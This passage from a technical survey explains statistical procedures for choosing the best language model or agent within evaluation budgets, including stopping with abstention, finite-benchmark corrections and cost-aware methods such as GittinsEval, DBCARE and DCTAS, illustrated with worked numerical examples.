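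The evaluator cannot choose the size of the set in advance, and may still have to pick one model from it. Price can sometimes settle the choice. In the SWE-bench comparison, four cheaper runs could not be statistically distinguished from the $170.78 leader, and Srinivasan and Menzies suggest testing such candidates further before paying for the expensive one. The guarantee above does not cover their group of five, because the correction they used is designed to limit the share of false findings among the differences declared significant, not the chance of leaving out the best agent.

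### Stopping without a decision

A δ-correct stopping rule can also be combined with a cap on the number of evaluations. If the procedure reaches the cap before satisfying the rule, it reports "undecided". The probability of returning a wrong model is still at most δ for every set of means, because the cap can only replace an answer with "undecided", but the evaluator is no longer guaranteed an answer. With a cap of 8,000 total evaluations, the e-process would usually end undecided even with B at 0.78, where sequential halving picks A about 97% of the time.

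Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, give undecided runs a limit of their own. The experimenter allows a share δ of wrong recommendations and a share α of undecided runs, both averaged over a known normal prior. Their procedure works in five steps:

1. Evaluate all the models equally often and check whether the leader is ahead by more than a threshold.
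2. If it is not, halve the threshold and try again with roughly four times as many fresh evaluations, down to a smallest threshold.
3. If it is, use the observed gaps to estimate how hard it would be to confirm the leader.
4. If the difficulty is below a limit calculated from the prior, run one fresh batch and return the leader if its lead is large enough.
5. In every other case, return the leader with probability δ/(α + δ) and report "undecided" otherwise.

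Step 5 uses up the remaining error allowance on guesses. The number of evaluations is capped, so the run ends even if the models are exactly tied.

Near-ties can make the average cost of a δ-correct procedure infinite under a prior, as Jang and colleagues proved, so leaving a few of them undecided saves a lot of compute. For small α and δ, Huang and colleagues show that the lowest possible average number of evaluations is, up to a constant factor,

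> κ² / (α + δ) × [1 + ln((α + δ)/δ)]

where κ measures how much prior probability lies near a tie between the two best models. If δ is 0.001 and every run must give an answer, the factor multiplying κ² is 1,000. Allowing 9.9% of runs to end undecided reduces it to 56. With α = 0 their procedure also removes the extra logarithm from Jang and colleagues' upper bound. But, as with Jang and colleagues' guarantee, neither limit protects a particular pair of models.

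A low error rate means little unless the evaluator also reports how many comparisons were undecided. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed completed benchmarks to find how many tasks a partial run needs before it reproduces the final verdict on two agents. Huang required an error rate of at most 5% in each direction, adequate coverage of the different kinds of task, and at most 25% of comparisons undecided. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks met the error and coverage limits, but 93.6% of comparisons were still undecided. Meeting all the requirements took 90% of the tasks, compared with 15% on AppWorld, a benchmark of agents that operate apps.

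*ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) reports each partial comparison as one of four results: the new agent is better by a required amount, it is not, the run needs more tasks, or the budget has ended without enough evidence. The report also includes the rule behind the result and the kinds of task still missing.

The size of the required lead can greatly change how many tasks are needed. On SWE-bench Lite, 95% of the tasks was not enough when Huang asked only which agent scored higher, but 55% was enough with a required lead of five points, and 35% with ten. A required lead still leaves some hard cases, because deciding whether A leads by more than five points is as hard when the true difference is exactly five as deciding which model is better when they are exactly tied. On SWE-bench Verified, 90% of the tasks were needed whether the required lead was zero, five or ten points. Selection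 within ε avoids the problem because either of two nearly tied leaders is an acceptable answer.

### This benchmark or future tasks

Suppose the target is the score on one fixed benchmark, as it is for Tolochinsky and colleagues, and each model always gives the same answers. Then resolving a near-tie requires at most one complete run of each model, and an exact tie shows up in the final scores.

Intervals should therefore narrow faster as the unseen items run out. If a benchmark has M items and a model has answered n of them, drawn at random without repeats, the standard error of its average is

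> σ/√n × √((M − n)/(M − 1))

The second factor is close to 1 early on and reaches zero when n = M. With 285 of 300 items answered, it is 0.22, so the interval is less than a quarter as wide as one that treats the items as a sample from an unlimited supply. The same factor applies to the difference between two models that answer the same items. A lead becomes final once it exceeds the number of items left.

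Huang's main rule does not use this factor, which probably explains part of the difficulty on SWE-bench Lite. The rule measures uncertainty by resampling the observed tasks with replacement, and it left 27% of comparisons undecided even when 95% of the tasks had been observed. He also tried a bound designed for sampling without replacement, but it required even more tasks. That bound depends on the possible range of the scores, not on how much they actually vary. Tolochinsky and colleagues mention another bound for sampling without replacement, the Bernstein–Serfling inequality, which takes the variance into account.

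When a model's outputs are random, its score remains somewhat uncertain even after it has answered every benchmark question once. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) give each question its own probability of a right answer and aim to estimate the average of these probabilities over the benchmark. They construct intervals for a single model's average that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. In some of their tests, choosing questions uniformly at random narrowed the intervals faster than more elaborate adaptive rules did.

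The next table shows how much the target matters when A's accuracy is 0.80 and B's is 0.799. It assumes a benchmark of 12,000 items, about the size of MMLU-Pro, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers to an item. On a fifth of the items, each model is right half the time, and on the rest it always gives the same result. The last two rows show when A would outscore B with 95% probability in a single comparison.

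| What "best" refers to | Uncertainty after one complete run | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in one run of this benchmark | none | at most 12,000 |
| Highest average over repeated runs of this benchmark | random outputs | about 271,000, or 23 complete runs |
| Highest accuracy on future items of the same kind | random outputs and choice of items | about 434,000, all on new items |

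In the first row, the winner is certain after 12,000 answers from each model. But if A is slightly better on future items, B would have the higher score on about 39% of benchmarks of this size. "95% confidence that A is best" could refer to any of the three rows, so the evaluator has to name the target before choosing a stopping rule.

The agent studies use similar data but define the right answer differently. Huang treats the result on the completed benchmark as correct and says that his results do not extend to future tasks. By that standard, the $170.78 agent in Srinivasan and Menzies' data is better than the $34.16 one because it solved seven more of the 48 tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies test whether the two agents have the same underlying probability of success, and 48 tasks were too few to tell.

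## What if a wrong choice can be given a price?

The experimenter must choose T for fixed-budget selection or δ for fixed-confidence selection, but often has no particular reason to prefer one value to another. A 5% limit is a convention, and Chick and colleagues ask whether it should be the same when an observation costs a hundredth of a cent as when it costs $100,000. Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, similarly complain that the bandit literature gives practitioners little help in choosing either number.

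Both papers replace the two constraints with a single sum to minimise:

> expected total cost = expected cost of the evaluations + expected loss from choosing a worse model

The second term is the opportunity cost, which appeared earlier as a stopping criterion with a limit set by the experimenter. Here the experimenter sets no limit, because the price of an evaluation and the price of a mistake determine both the number of evaluations and the error probability.

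Chick and colleagues call this approach "economics of selection" and trace it to a 1961 paper by Herman Chernoff, who wanted to decide whether an unknown mean was positive or negative while minimizing the sum of sampling cost and expected loss. Chernoff thought the existing sequential tests "rather primitive" because they ignored the loss from a wrong decision.

### Accuracy and compute in one unit

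Adding the two terms requires a common unit. Suppose a company will use its chosen model to answer a million questions, and each wrong answer costs it one cent. A percentage point of accuracy is then worth $100. Suppose also that testing a model on one benchmark item costs one cent.

In the running example, choosing B (accuracy 0.78) over A (0.80) loses $200. If an experimenter knows the size of the gap but not which model is ahead, the fixed-size comparison with the lowest total expected cost tests each model on about 1,170 items, under the normal approximation. The answers cost $23, the expected loss from a wrong choice is another $23, and the error probability is 12%. If the company had 100 million questions to answer, the best size would be about 7,290 items per model, with an error probability of 0.15%.

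If B's accuracy were 0.799, the wrong choice would lose only $10 over a million questions. The best plan would then be to skip testing and choose a model by coin toss, for an expected loss of $5.

A company can sometimes estimate the price of a wrong choice, but a research group publishing a benchmark usually can't say what a point of accuracy is worth to its readers. The loss can also be measured in units other than money. Chick and colleagues suggest that a clinical trial could count patients, weighing those who receive the inferior treatment during the trial against those who would receive it afterwards if the trial led to the wrong choice.

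### An example with two candidates

Chick and colleagues work through a case with two candidates, one with an unknown mean θ and one with a known mean of zero. Single observations of the first candidate have a standard deviation of 100,000. The prior for θ is normal, centred on zero, and carries as much information as five observations, so its standard deviation is 100,000/√5, or about 44,700. Each observation costs 1, in the same unit as θ.

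Without any data, the two candidates look equally good, and choosing either one has an expected loss of about 17,800. After n observations, the expected loss is

> 17,841 × (1 − √(n/(n + 5)))

The first few observations are therefore much more valuable than later ones. The table applies the formula to several sample sizes and two prices.

| Observations | Expected loss | Total at a price of 1 | Total at a price of 1/8 |
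|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,841 | 17,841 | 17,841 |
| 20 | 1,884 | 1,904 | 1,886 |
| 100 | 430 | 530 | 442 |
| 207 | 212 | 418.6 | 237 |
| 594 | 75 | 669 | 148.9 |

The best fixed sample size is 207 when the price per observation is 1, and 594 when it is 1/8. For large n the expected loss is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the best size grows with the square root of the factor by which the price falls. An eightfold fall in price therefore nearly triples the best size.

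The price doesn't have to be exact. If an experimenter misjudges it by a factor of two and chooses the sample size accordingly, the cost is only about 6% higher than necessary. An error by a factor of eight adds about 60%. A mistaken prior also raises the cost. If the true means were spread ten times more narrowly than the prior assumes, 207 observations would cost about 4% more than the best sample size. If they were spread ten times more widely, 207 observations would cost about 71% more.

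### Stopping early, and with how much evidence

A fixed sample size of 207 wastes observations when the first few are enough to decide. After every observation, the adaptive version compares the expected result of stopping now with the expected result of taking one more observation and then continuing optimally. Solving this problem numerically gives a boundary for the posterior mean on either side of zero. Sampling continues while the posterior mean is close to zero and stops when it crosses either boundary.

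In the example, the adaptive rule takes 119 observations on average and has an expected total cost of about 195 (189 in a simulation of 10,000 runs), less than half that of the best fixed size. But the number of observations has a standard deviation of 164, larger than its mean, so an experimenter still can't predict the cost of a particular run. When the variance is known, though, the stopping time has a finite upper limit, even for an exact tie, where a δ-correct procedure may run forever.

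The posterior probability required for stopping is higher early in the run than later, whereas a 95% threshold stays fixed. After 20 observations, the posterior for θ has a standard deviation of 20,000, so a 10% chance that the leading candidate is the wrong one carries an expected loss of about 950. After 495 observations, the standard deviation is about 4,500, and the same 10% chance carries an expected loss of about 210. Another observation costs 1 in both cases, but there is much more to gain from it early in the run.

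A stopping rule based only on the value of the next observation is much easier to compute but tends to end runs too soon. A single observation may be unable to change the choice even when fifty could, so it can seem worth less than its price. Chick and colleagues tested such a rule with five candidates. It did well when the observed gaps quickly exposed weak candidates. When observations were cheap, it often stopped too early and made expensive mistakes. A fixed-confidence procedure that ignored prices could then have a lower total cost.

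### GittinsEval

*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* brings this approach to language models with a method called GittinsEval. The candidates are configurations, such as a model combined with a prompt and a sampling temperature, and the aim is a high benchmark score minus the price of the evaluations. GittinsEval works as follows:

1. Give every configuration the same normal prior for its score. The general version uses a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2.
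2. Compute an index for each configuration from its posterior mean, the remaining uncertainty and the price of its next batch of items.
3. Evaluate the unfinished configuration with the highest index on a new batch, and update its posterior.
4. Stop when the highest index belongs to a configuration that has answered every item.

The index, named after the statistician John Gittins, is the score that a guaranteed alternative would need for the experimenter to stop evaluating this configuration and take the alternative. Suppose a configuration has one batch left and a posterior mean of 0.70, and the last batch will move that mean up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. The batch costs as much as 0.005 of accuracy is worth. The index is then the value that satisfies

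> average of max(final score, index) − 0.005 = index

which is about 0.745. If the batch cost twice as much, the index would fall to about 0.725. If the standard deviation were half as large, it would be about 0.712. A finished configuration has no uncertainty left, so its index is simply its benchmark score. With a finished rival at 0.73, GittinsEval would therefore evaluate the last batch in the first case and stop in the other two.

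When several batches remain, the calculation works backwards from the last one. The difference between a configuration's index and its posterior mean depends on the price and the number of batches completed, but not on the mean, so GittinsEval can compute these differences once, store them in a table and look them up during the run.

The optimality theorem covers steps 3 and 4 when the indices are exact. Under a normal model with independent configurations, no policy has a higher expected score minus price among those that work in whole batches and return only a configuration that has answered the whole benchmark. The theorem does not cover two things GittinsEval does in practice. It approximates the indices on a grid, and it can recommend an unfinished configuration at any time, choosing the one with the highest posterior mean minus one posterior standard deviation. The theorem also holds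 only on average over the prior. Because GittinsEval assumes independence, it does not use the tendency of models to fail on the same questions.

The researchers replayed recorded answers on GSM8K, on PIQA (questions about everyday physical objects), on AlpacaEval and on the 57 subjects of MMLU, where 15 models and 100 prompt templates gave 1,500 configurations per subject. The recommended configuration was often almost as good as the best one after 1% to 2% of the full evaluation. The stopping rule typically ended the run later, at 1% to 10%, partly because it has to wait for some configuration to finish the benchmark. With 122 configurations on GSM8K, finishing just one takes 0.8% of the full evaluation.

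Some of the strongest results come from a version whose prior reflects how hard each benchmark is, and that information came from the same recorded scores. For a new benchmark, it would have to come from related tasks. The general prior remained competitive but usually had higher regret.

A parameter λ converts prices into accuracy. The researchers tried three values:

| λ | Items worth one point of accuracy, at equal prices | Effect in the replays |
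|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | stopped very early, often with higher regret at low budgets |
| 0.0001 | 100 | low regret, stopping typically at 1% to 10% of the full cost |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | usually stopped later, and on some MMLU subjects not within 10% of the full cost |

They chose λ = 0.0001 because it worked well on these benchmarks, and they leave how to choose it to future work. Choosing λ this way partly defeats the purpose of pricing mistakes. A user who knows what accuracy is worth can calculate λ, but tuning it until the stopping times look reasonable is as arbitrary as picking T or δ. The reported range of 1% to 10% also applies only to a λ selected on the same data.

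### DBCARE

An experimenter without a prior can plan for the worst case instead. In the example with one unknown mean, Chick and colleagues find the fixed sample size that minimises the total cost at the least favourable value of θ. This size is 416, about twice the Bayesian size, and the worst-case total cost is about 1,250. If the variance is also unknown, the worst-case cost has no limit, because noisier candidates can always make sampling more expensive. Their two-stage procedures therefore need either an upper limit on the variance or an estimate of it from a first batch.

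Harding and Kandasamy designed an adaptive procedure for this setting, DBCARE (dynamically budgeted cost-adapted risk-minimizing elimination). Like racing, it evaluates the remaining models in rounds and drops any that trail the leader by more than a confidence margin. But it also caps the evaluations per model, and if several models reach the cap, it returns the one with the highest average. The cap comes from the price. If c is the price of one evaluation, k the number of remaining models and σ the noise level, the cap per model is

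> 0.55 × σ^(2/3) / ((k − 1) × c)^(2/3)

The cap rises as models drop out, so the close contenders get more evaluations. A second version assigns a fixed penalty of 1 to any wrong choice, however small the gap, and caps evaluations per model at 1/(e × k × c), with e ≈ 2.718. With two models, c = 0.0001 and σ = 1, the first cap is 256 evaluations per model and the second is 1,839. The second is larger because a wrong choice between nearly tied models carries almost no penalty in the first version but the full penalty in the second.

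The next table compares DBCARE with the experimenter who knows the gap and with the earlier one-sided e-process, which guarantees a 5% error limit for four models. The example is again A and B and the company with a million questions. The e-process figures count only the answers from A and B, and assume that the observed accuracies equal the true ones.

| B's true accuracy | Loss if B is chosen | Total cost, gap known | Total cost, DBCARE | Cost of answers, e-process |
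|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | $200 | $47 | $74 | $186 |
| 0.799 | $10 | $5 | $74 | $112,000 |

In both rows DBCARE normally runs to its cap of about 3,480 items per model, because its confidence margin is still eight points wide at that point. When B's accuracy is 0.799, the run costs $70, but the choice is worth at most $10. This can't be known beforehand, and the cap keeps the waste small compared with the $112,000 that a 5% guarantee would cost.

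Some of this waste is unavoidable. Harding and Kandasamy prove that guessing is close to the best policy when the gap is small enough, but always guessing does badly when the gap is large. DBCARE's worst-case total cost is at most the lowest possible multiplied by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of models.

They also simulated pairs of models with many different gaps, using a price of 0.0001 per evaluation and 100,000 runs per setting. They compared DBCARE with sequential halving at budgets of 10 and 500, and with a fixed-confidence elimination procedure at δ = 0.1 and 0.01. DBCARE did well across all the gaps, while each of the other four did badly on some. The budget of 10 was too small for moderate gaps, and the budget of 500 was wasteful for large ones. Both fixed-confidence versions used too many evaluations on small gaps.

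A budget of 500 evaluations always costs 0.05, and a budget of ten costs only 0.001. With normal scores, a standard deviation of 1 and a fixed penalty for errors, ten evaluations pick the wrong model less than once in a thousand runs when the gap is 2. When the gap is 0.5, they pick the wrong model about 21% of the time, and the larger budget is far better. But sequential halving with two candidates is equal allocation, so these simulations mainly test the effect of a badly chosen T or δ. They don't show that DBCARE would beat a fixed budget chosen with the price and a likely gap in mind.

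Chick and colleagues compared their price-based two-stage procedures with fixed-budget and fixed-confidence ones, using five candidates and prices from 1/16 to 64 per observation. No procedure had the lowest total cost in every configuration. The price-based procedures did better against the fixed-confidence one when observations were expensive. How they compared with the fixed budget of 3,200 depended on whether that budget suited the problem.

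### When some models cost more to query

So far every evaluation has had the same price, but real prices vary widely. In the AlpacaEval data used to test GittinsEval, the most expensive model, Claude 3 Opus, cost about 680 times as much per answer as the cheapest. In GittinsEval, a higher price lowers a model's index, which delays its evaluation.

Unequal prices are harder to handle under a fixed budget. Guha (2026) notes in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* that the Gittins index is not optimal when a hard budget precedes a single final choice. Money spent on one model can't be spent on the others, so the models can't be valued separately. Finding the best policy with unequal prices is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known and most researchers doubt that one exists. For equal prices, Guha gives efficient methods that guarantee 43% of the best achievable value in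 general and close to 63% under further conditions.

For fixed confidence, Gharat and colleagues minimise the total price of a series of duels. In each duel, two models answer the same request, a person picks the better answer, and the experimenter pays for both. The best model is the one that beats each of the others more than half the time. The models below it don't need a consistent ranking, and real preferences often don't provide one. On one set of vision tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash usually beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro usually beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three.

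To rule a model out, it is enough to show that some other model beats it, and that other model need not be the best. Their algorithm, DCTAS, looks for the opponent that provides the most evidence per unit of price:

> kl(m's chance of winning, 0.5) / (price of m + price of its opponent)

Here m is the model to rule out, and kl is the same measure of evidence as in Garivier and Kaufmann's stopping rule. Gharat and colleagues illustrate this with three models. Model 1 beats model 2 in 63% of duels and model 3 in 65%, and model 2 beats model 3 in 60%. Models 2 and 3 cost 1 per answer. When model 1 is also cheap, duels against it are the best way to rule out both rivals because it wins most clearly. Once model 1 costs more than about 3.5 per answer, duels against model 2 become the cheaper way to rule out model 3.

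At a price of 4 for model 1, the change requires about 54% more duels but lowers the theoretical minimum cost by 4%. At a price of 19, it requires the same number of extra duels and lowers the minimum cost by a third. A procedure that minimised the number of evaluations would choose the more expensive plan in both cases.

The savings on real data were smaller. On four sets of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, DCTAS cost 2.4% to 5.9% less than a version that ignored prices, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped on all four. A less conservative stopping rule, with the same way of choosing duels, cut the cost by a further 40% to 48% on three sets and 4% on the other. These tests used δ = 10⁻¹⁰, far stricter than most evaluators need, because the theory applies as δ approaches zero.

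### No guarantee for anyone else

Unlike a procedure that minimises total cost, DCTAS comes with an error limit that its user can quote to others. In the example with one unknown mean, 207 observations give the wrong answer 39% of the time if θ is 2,000. Reducing that to 5% would take about 6,800 observations. The extra 6,600 would reduce the expected loss from about 770 to 100, which isn't worth it for whoever pays for them.

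A company's stopping point reflects only its own stakes. If the company has one million questions to answer, a reader with 100 million would want far more evidence, whereas a 95% confidence level means the same to both. The experimenter could run an e-process alongside a price-based rule, since the e-process's guarantee holds whatever the reason for stopping. But evidence strong enough to convince outsiders usually takes longer to collect than the price of a wrong choice justifies. In the A and B example, with B's accuracy at 0.78, the e-process would usually still be below its threshold when DBCARE stopped.
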